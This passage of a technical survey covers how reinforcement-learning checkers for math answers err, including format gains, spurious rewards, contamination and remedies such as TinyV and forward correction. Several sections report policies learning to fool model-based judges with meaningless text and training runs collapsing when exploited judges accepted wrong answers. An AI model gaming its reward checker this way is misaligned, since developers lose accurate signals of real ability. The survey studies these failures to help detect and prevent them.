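| All wrong | 3 unboxed | 0 | −1.29 | −0.06 |
| One right | 1 right, boxed | 1.1 | +2.62 | +0.91 |
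| One right | 4 wrong, boxed | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| One right | 3 wrong, unboxed | 0 | −0.54 | −0.19 |

In the group where every answer is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the small weight, so a weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages of +0.77 and −1.29. Each boxed response gets a positive advantage on all its tokens, including those in the wrong arithmetic. If the trainer subtracts only the mean, the small weight keeps the advantages small.

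A policy that rarely solves its problems may be trained strongly to box its answers and to do little else. This can still help later, because the checker can read the occasional correct answer. Once every response in a group has a box, the format term adds the same amount to each reward and drops out of the advantages. In the second group, the single correct answer has the largest effect on the advantages, and the format term only makes them more negative for unboxed responses than for boxed incorrect ones.

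### How much of a reported gain is format

Developers often train a model on mathematics, test it on other subjects and take a higher score there as a sign that its reasoning has transferred. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu measured how much of that improvement comes from where the model writes its answer. For each test, Lyu generated responses from a base model and from the same model after reinforcement learning. Lyu then scored each response twice, once with an extractor copied from public code and once with a new extractor that accepts a stated answer in a box or in the text and applies the same rules to both models.

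The *reported gain* is the rise in accuracy measured with the public extractor. The *answer gain* is the rise measured with Lyu's extractor. The *format gain* is the reported gain minus the answer gain, and the *format share* is the format gain divided by the reported gain.

ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, provides an example. When asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its successor ended with a boxed B. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first response wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, this extractor measured a gain of 30.6 points, while Lyu's measured 9.8. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the larger figure, were format gain.

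Even the 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses but in only 7 of its successor's. Qwen2.5-Math's more lenient extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, mostly because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. With that extractor, the gain was only 1.0 point. Language models grading the full responses to a sample of 80 questions marked both models correct 90% of the time.

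The tests compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge and two broader sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. The format share, which is the fraction of the gain that disappeared with Lyu's extractor, was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

Most of the difference came from the successor models boxing their answers more often. Among responses with an answer Lyu's extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58.3% of their successors'. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both kinds of model boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. The 82% is therefore not a reason to discount gains on those two tests.

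The figure also depends mostly on three of the four pairs, which start from Qwen models and supply 98.5% of the total reported gain. Lyu pooled only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%. The share varies more with the choice of extractor. It was 85% and 83% with the two extractors that read only boxes, but 56% with Qwen2.5-Math's, which also reads letters in the text.

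Format still accounted for 79% of the gain when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, compared with 86% when it didn't. In a pilot with a third prompt, the share was only 31% for one pair on MMLU, because the base model often gave no readable answer and Lyu's measure counts learning to state one as an answer gain. That improvement could also be classed as format.

Lyu wrote the second extractor, so the result might reflect that extractor's rules. To check, Lyu had two language models each read 2,720 responses without being told which model had written them or which option was correct. A third model settled disagreements, and no person read the responses. The format share based on these readings was 77%. When Lyu's extractor found an answer, it matched the models' reading 98.6% of the time. Lyu had also set a test in advance for whether the readings and the extractor agreed on the format share,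 but the sample was too small for a conclusive result.

The format share was only 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%, on a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with the DAPO recipe. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the successor rarely used a box unless asked, so there was little increase in boxing to measure. Lyu had declared beforehand that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. A single pair can't show whether the size, the recipe or the base model caused the drop.

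Lyu also didn't separate format gain from the rest of any published gain. The developers of the four successors used their own prompt and an evaluation script based on Qwen2.5-Math's, which reads letters in the text, so their published gains may contain less format gain. But the conditions for format gain are common. In 18 recent releases, Lyu found 17 results on multiple-choice questions outside the training subject, and at least 13 of them came from a program reading generated text.

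### Rewards that don't depend on the right answer

If a model can gain so much by moving its answers, a reward given only for boxing an answer should raise some scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this, along with several rewards that carry even less information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems each time and changed only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

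| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

The reward for boxing recovered almost half of the gain from correct rewards, and the random reward mentioned earlier did even better. Rewarding mostly correct responses would not explain the random reward's gain, because GRPO also penalises the unrewarded responses, which were just as likely to be correct.

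The boxing reward did more than teach the model to put its answers in a box. Before training, 65% of the model's responses included Python code as part of the reasoning, though the model couldn't run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and much less often without. Every weak or random reward raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more. When Shao and colleagues gave the boxing reward only to responses without Python, it stopped helping, which would not be expected if the gain came only from boxing answers.

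Making the model start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points with no training. A reward for the word "python" also helped this model, but the same kind of reward ruined the arithmetic of the models studied by Egashira and colleagues. Whether a habit accompanies right or wrong answers can differ between models.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the correct-answer reward but cut the training data to one problem, which is to find the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The stored answer is 12.8, although the correct value is about 12.7. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

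Even so, training on this problem worked nearly as well as training on 1,209 problems. The table gives MATH-500 scores for the best checkpoints, which Wang and colleagues chose by test score.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2 | 43.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
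| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 46.4 | 45.4 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B starts at about the score the base version reaches after training, and training it on one problem adds just 1.2 points. Much of the base version's gain may therefore come from learning what ordinary instruction training teaches, such as finishing with a readable answer. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute a large part of the gain to format, both for the full dataset and for some single problems. Lyu notes that rewarding format alone recovers most of the gain in this setting.

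Format probably explains only part of the improvement. The policy solved its one training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with no reward, only a term that encourages more varied text, raised its MATH-500 score by 27.4 points. A base model's score before fine-tuning is evidently a poor measure of what it can do.

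*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training a model on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves its performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and attributes this to the skills the problem exercises. Lyu's results suggest scoring the answers with a second extractor before crediting such gains to reasoning.

### Why a random reward might help

Researchers have considered the model's strength in mathematics as a third explanation, besides GRPO's clipping rule and benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data.

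The clipping limit is a proportion of a token's old probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which it can't reach because no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off upward pushes on rare tokens sooner than on common ones. The pushes then don't cancel, and the policy drifts towards what it already does most, such as reasoning in code.

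When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, random rewards gave no reliable gain. But results varied widely with the random seed, and some runs without clipping also reached high scores. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the revised version of February 2026 attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They bound the effect of clipping and conclude that it gives no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. In their account, clipping makes the policy more certain of its usual outputs, which doesn't by itself improve them.

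A benchmark is *contaminated* if its problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could often complete the rest word for word, and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the model, it completed no problems and answered 2.0% correctly. On this view, random rewards lead the model to recall answers it has already seen.

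Wu and colleagues then trained the model on arithmetic problems that a program had generated after the model's release. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network involved in such recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes much of what must be proved to support the contamination explanation.

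Qwen may be good enough at mathematics that even noisy updates bring out its ability. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models gained less from random rewards, which fits this idea. Wu and colleagues reject it because a strong model should also have improved on the new arithmetic problems. But those problems have answers such as 8586.00036544592, and a habit that helps with competition algebra may not help with long decimals.

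Part of the gain may only make up for a poor prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, lowers the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post accompanying the work of Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model's score with better prompting, which requires no training.

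### Llama, OLMo2 and the missing experiments

Random rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo2 models, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. Making models start with Python also hurt performance outside the Qwen family, lowering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

One OLMo2 model, the version with supervised fine-tuning, benefited from a reward that ignores correctness. It wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. The boxing reward alone lowered its score, but combining it with a ban on Python raised the score by 8.9 points. This supports Shao and colleagues' broader claim that such rewards work by changing which existing habits a model uses.

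Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another model family, and conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation. The Llama result is the stronger evidence because QwQ comes from the developers of Qwen and may share its contamination. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

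The explanations can be partly true together. Clipping could be how noise strengthens a habit, and recall could be the habit it strengthens. Still, they predict different results in some experiments with random rewards:

| Experiment | Clipping | Contamination | Model strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping disabled, many random seeds | gain disappears | no clear prediction | gain remains |
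| Competition problems written after the model's release | gain remains | gain disappears | gain remains |
| A weaker model that has seen the test problems | gain remains if its habits are useful | gain remains | gain shrinks |

The existing results don't settle any row. For new competition problems, Shao and colleagues used AIME 2025, where rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. This is only weak evidence for contamination, because the test has just 30 problems and each one changes the score by 3.3 points. Comparing Qwen with Llama can't separate contamination from strength, because Llama is both weaker at mathematics and worse at completing the test problems from memory. OLMo would be a better subject, since its training data are public and researchers can search them for the test problems or add some deliberately.

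Each of these experiments would also need the best available prompt for the untrained model and a second extractor for all the responses. Otherwise, a change in format could be mistaken for any of the three causes. For ordinary training runs, Shao and colleagues recommend comparing a new reward with a random one and a format-only one, on models from several families. If a string-matching reward doesn't beat both on the same model, the result doesn't show that its reference answers taught the policy anything.

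## Correcting or replacing the string match

A developer who keeps the string match can test it before training, have a second program recheck the answers it rejects, or adjust the training update for its errors. A developer who replaces it can have a trained model judge every answer, or reward the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. Most of these remedies target false negatives, the more common error in checkers that match answers, but some remedies add false positives, which can do more damage.

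### Testing the checker before training

A developer can find many false negatives in advance by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, as Xin's audit did, and running the checker on each original answer paired with its rewrite. Xu and colleagues sorted false negatives into 31 kinds, which gives the developer a list of rewrites to try. The first two columns of the table come from their examples, and the third adds a wrong answer that a careless fix would accept.

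| Reference | Correct rewrite | Wrong answer to test with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `3.14` | `3,14` | `314` |
| `1,3` | `1 and 3` | `13` |
| `6\frac{1}{64}` | `6.015625` | `6/64` |
| `(-\infty, -5)` | `k < -5` | `k \le -5` |
| `(6,3),(9,3),(9,5),(54,5)` | `(9,3),(6,3),(54,5),(9,5)` | `(3,6),(3,9),(5,9),(5,54)` |

The test needs wrong answers because a checker that accepts everything would pass with correct rewrites alone. The developer should also review the rewrites by hand. For example, Xu and colleagues list `x^1, x^2` as a correct way to write `x_1, x_2`, but it normally means x and x squared.

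If the checker can't handle some kinds of answer, the developer can drop those problems or convert them to integer answers. Dropping them can make the model worse at such problems. Xu and colleagues trained two models with the same rule-based checker, once on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers and once on 5,000 problems prone to false negatives. They tested the models on HardVerify-Math, their own set of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, and used a language model to grade the results. The two models scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower when trained on the easily checked answers. The two training sets came from different collections, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

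Testing in advance adds no computation to training, but the policy's answers change as it learns. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

### Rereading the rejected answers

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a small language model that works behind a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. The two programs score a response like this:

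1. Prime Verifier compares the boxed answer with the reference. If it accepts the answer, the reward is 1 and TinyV doesn't run.
2. If it rejects the answer, TinyV reads the problem, the reference and the answer, and outputs "True" or "False".
3. The reward is 1 for "True" and 0 for "False".

If the policy answers "72 clips" to Natalia's problem, TinyV can use the question to work out that the unit changes nothing.

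To make TinyV, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 examples, half labelled "True" and half "False". Some examples came from their audit of rejected responses. For others, a larger model wrote variants of correct answers, and language models confirmed that these were still correct.

They trained two policies with GRPO on 5,000 problems, with and without TinyV. The table shows the final scores.

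| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| *Average* | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, and each training step takes about 6% longer. But most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math. Without that test, the gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points, and the larger one depends mainly on AMC, where the 4.8-point gain is probably only four problems. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the rules had already produced false negatives, so the gains would probably be smaller with a typical dataset. On the other hand, Prime Verifier graded the last three tests, which may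 have favoured policies trained to satisfy it.

TinyV probably helps by giving more groups a gradient. In an earlier experiment without TinyV, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for 50% of prompts early in training, compared with 35% for language-model judges.

Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, as Gupta and Joshi point out. This matters because rereading rejections can only add acceptances. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones, and the second checker then accepts 80% of the correct answers it sees and 5% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 responses, the results depend on the policy:

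| Correct responses | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers let in | Precision afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 40 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 8 | 45 | 69% |

J rises from 0.90 to 0.93 in both cases, so if the errors were random, the second checker would slightly strengthen the signal even for the weak policy. But the 5% may share a pattern that the policy can learn to reproduce.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with Math-Verify as the first checker and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the second. The model had no special training in checking answers and reasons in writing before giving its verdict. The table shows precision and recall on a fixed set of responses.

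| Dataset | Math-Verify alone | Model alone | Math-Verify, then model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 0.999 / 0.951 | 0.991 / 0.780 | 0.992 / 0.976 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.995 / 0.935 | 0.979 / 0.774 | 0.986 / 0.968 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.997 / 0.953 | 0.982 / 0.769 | 0.989 / 0.979 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.988 / 0.877 | 0.948 / 0.721 | 0.954 / 0.903 |

Rereading raised recall by about 3 points, but it also raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong, from 1.2% to 4.6% on Skywork-OR1. The model alone missed more correct answers than the rules did, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overthinking simple cases. Running the rules first therefore improves accuracy as well as saving time.

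When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, the combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 for Math-Verify alone, but took 25.7% longer. The written reasoning probably accounts for the extra time. Xu and colleagues tried a version of TinyV that reasons first and found it too slow to be practical.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second model to check answers. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. It nevertheless did worse in training because, as mentioned earlier, the policy learned to fool it with meaningless text, after about 450 steps. The best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above Math-Verify alone. On Skywork-OR1, the result was 55.5, against 58.7 for the rules. Running the rules first did not stop the policy from fooling the checker, because every answer the rules reject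 goes to the checker, including the meaningless ones.

A different second model, xVerify-3B, didn't have this problem. It gives its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout the run.

### Correcting the update for a known error rate

A trainer can also leave every verdict unchanged and allow for the share that are wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues derive two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both assume that errors are random and that *J* = 1 − *f* − *n* is positive, where *f* is the false-positive rate and *n* is the false-negative rate.

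The *backward correction* replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − *f*)/*J*. If *n* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, an accepted response earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But the trainer has to know *n* and *f*, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies random variation in the rewards.

The *forward correction* needs only *n*. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by *n* if the checker accepts the response and by *n* − 1 if the checker rejects it. With the same error rates, these multipliers are +0.2 and −0.8.

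| Response | Accepted | Rejected | Average weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 80% at +0.2 | 20% at −0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | 10% at +0.2 | 90% at −0.8 | −0.7 |

On average, the update therefore leaves correct responses alone and pushes down wrong ones with a weight of −J. This still teaches the policy to answer correctly, because probabilities add up to 1 and making wrong responses less likely makes correct ones more likely. The gradients of the log-probability average to zero over everything the policy might write, so the contribution of the wrong responses is equal and opposite to that of the correct ones. The expected update is therefore J times the update from a perfect checker. The false-positive rate changes the size of this update but not its direction.

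GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, because they only shift or rescale the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide the corrected values by the group's standard deviation, and by default the forward correction doesn't subtract the group mean either. In the earlier group where the checker accepted two of eight responses, the advantages were +1.73 for accepted responses and −0.58 for rejected ones. With the forward correction, they become +0.2 and −0.8. A group of eight rejections now produces a gradient too, because each response gets −0.8.

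#### Estimating the false-negative rate

To estimate *n* during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rejected responses to TinyV. Suppose the rules accept 400 of 1,000 responses and reject 600. TinyV reads 60 of the rejected ones and judges 5 to be correct, which suggests that about 50 of the 600 are correct. The estimate is then

n = 50 / (50 + 400) ≈ 0.11.

The trainer averages this with earlier estimates, giving the old value a weight of 0.9 and the new one 0.1. The calculation assumes that every answer the rules accept is correct and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV had also accepted three wrong answers, the estimate would be 0.17.

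TinyV's mistakes may have been a problem in practice. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues sent 8.1% of all responses to TinyV, which accepted 22.9% of them. If the responses sent to TinyV were a tenth of those the rules rejected, the rules rejected about 81% of all responses. If TinyV's judgments were also correct, the rules missed about 49% of the correct responses. Huang and colleagues' audit of real responses in mathematics found miss rates between 5% and 22%, so either the training problems were unusually hard to check or TinyV accepted many wrong answers.

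#### Results with added and real errors

In one experiment, Cai and colleagues added random errors to the rewards, with *f* at 0.1 and *n* at 0.2. Both corrections beat uncorrected training on most models and came close to matching training with clean rewards. Uncorrected training also hurt performance outside mathematics, lowering the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge from 73.9% to 43.9%. After training with the forward correction, its accuracy was 74.2%.

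In a harder experiment, the false-negative rate was set to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, which violates the assumption that errors are random. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 on six mathematics tests before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward correction.

The next table shows averages over the same six tests after training with real checkers and no added errors. The label "TinyV alone" is based on the assumption that the experiment's language-model judge was TinyV, the only such model the paper describes using for rewards.

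| Model | Before training | Rules only | TinyV alone | Rules, with 10% of rejections reread | The same, with forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

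The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points and slightly different figures for the format test, perhaps from another version of the paper. When Cai and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per problem and counted the problem as solved if any succeeded, the correction beat the rules on only two of the four models.

Rereading without the correction did worse than the rules on three of the four models, although Xu and colleagues found that TinyV helped. One difference is that they reread every rejection and chose training problems with many false negatives.

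The theory doesn't explain why the forward correction helps. Because the gradients average to zero, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. With random errors, the uncorrected rewards therefore already produce an update in the right direction on average. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that constants don't change the expected update, but say the correction can still affect real training through small batches, clipping and the KL term.

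Part of the gain may come from removing GRPO's normalisation. Setting *n* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference, though the true value was 0.2. The corrected run with format-dependent errors scored 31.9, slightly more than the 31.6 that the same model reached with the ordinary rules and no added errors. A run without normalisation that used an arbitrary constant in place of the estimate would help to separate the effect of removing normalisation from that of the correction.

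#### Wrong references that match the policy's mistakes

The wrong references in Zhu and Kang's study repeated the model's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on these references even when the trainer had the true error rates. Natalia's problem shows why. If its stored answer were 48, the checker would reject every 72 and accept every 48. With *n* at 0.2, a response of 72 would get a weight of −0.8 and one of 48 would get +0.2, so the update would favour the mistake. Changing *n* moves both weights by the same amount, so it can't reverse their order.

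The correction also can't identify which false positives a policy is learning to exploit. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against such errors.

### A trained model as the whole checker

A language model can replace the rules and judge every answer. In Huang and colleagues' audit, xVerify-3B recognised an average of 95% of correct answers across four mathematics datasets, compared with 93% for Math-Verify. Both had a precision of about 99%.

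A verifier that is more accurate on fixed responses may not improve training much. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward instead gained only 0.8 points, possibly because a policy can adapt to strict rules. They describe policies that learned to add a box so that Math-Verify would accept their answers, which would have removed some of the errors that xVerify was better at avoiding.

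A less suitable judge model can work worse than the rules. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, training with the judge alone gave final scores 1.2 to 11.5 points lower than training with the rules, and Llama scored lower after training than before. This would be unsurprising if the judge was TinyV, which Xu and colleagues trained to review rejected answers rather than to judge all answers.

Policies can also learn to exploit a model that judges their answers. Huang and colleagues tested several such judges on 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answers to 471 problems. One judge that reasons in writing accepted 77.9% of the answers of one kind. xVerify-3B accepted about 1% or less of each of the six kinds the researchers present as representative. They suggest that irrelevant text in an answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, and that it has less opportunity to influence a judge that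 gives its verdict directly.

Larger models are less prone to this problem but still have it. The general 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 1.2% of these answers on average, but its mathematical version accepted 12.0%. A checker can also be exploitable even if training shows no signs of exploitation. The reasoning model that improved training when used as a second checker accepted more than 20% of several kinds of bad answer, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this weakness.

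Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed because the policy found answers that the model judging them wrongly accepted. Fine-tuning the judge on known examples prevented such collapses, but a new search found other inputs that fooled it between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

In VeriFree, another method in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the policy writes its reasoning, and the trainer then calculates the probability that the policy would continue with the reference answer. The trainer uses that probability as the reward and doesn't judge the policy's own answer.

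Suppose that after one particular line of reasoning, the policy would answer "72" with probability 0.60, "72 clips" with probability 0.25 and "48" with probability 0.15. With an exact match, the reward is 1 if the policy happens to write "72" and 0 otherwise, so its average is

0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.60.

In the example, VeriFree gives a reward of 0.60 every time. This is the probability of the reference answer a* after some reasoning, P(a*), which is also the expected exact-match reward. If a* is the only correct answer and there is only one way to write it, P(a*) is also the probability of being correct. In the example, however, the policy would be correct 85% of the time. VeriFree therefore has the same false negatives as an exact match. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

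The advantage is that the reward no longer depends on which answer the policy happens to sample. Suppose eight lines of reasoning lead to the reference answer 1% of the time on average. Exact matching gives all eight a reward of zero about 92% of the time, and such a group has no gradient. VeriFree gives eight small probabilities that usually differ, so the trainer can still favour the better reasoning. But the two methods agree only in their average reward. If the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the updates can differ, and trivial differences between the eight probabilities can have a large effect.

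Long references cause another difficulty because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has 20 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9, the product is only 0.12. RLPR, a related method, instead uses the average token probability, which here is 0.9.

The average no longer equals the expected exact-match reward, and it gives partial credit to wrong answers. Suppose the reference "beta-thalassemia major" consists of three tokens, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1. The last is low because the policy is about to write "minor". Their product is 0.09, but their average is 0.65. As with word overlap, the reward is high because the wrong diagnosis shares most of its text with the right one.

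RLPR separates correct from incorrect responses well on general questions. Gupta and Joshi report a ROC-AUC of about 0.90, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a model-based one 0.69. However, probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. The same method also gets different scores in papers that grade the final answers differently.

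### Cost, errors removed and errors added

| Remedy | Extra cost | Errors it reduces | Errors it can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with rewritten answers | none during training | false negatives in the forms tested | false positives from loose fixes |
| Rereading rejections | 6% with TinyV, 25.7% with a reasoning model | false negatives, including differences in wording | false positives, some of them exploitable |
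| Forward correction | a second model on about 10% of rejections | none, since it adjusts the update instead | a badly estimated error rate |
| Trained model as the whole checker | a second model on every answer | false negatives that rules can't handle | exploitable false positives, and false negatives on simple answers |
| VeriFree | a probability calculation, but no second model | variation from sampling the answer | none beyond those of exact match |
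| RLPR | the same as VeriFree | very low rewards for long answers | partial credit for wrong answers |

The reported gains can't be used to rank these methods, because the studies used different policies, training problems and tests. TinyV's average gain, for example, would have been much smaller without the HardVerify-Math benchmark.

All of these methods fail when the reference answer is wrong, unless a second checker happens not to use it. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the only remedy that worked for wrong references was rechecking them and correcting the dataset.
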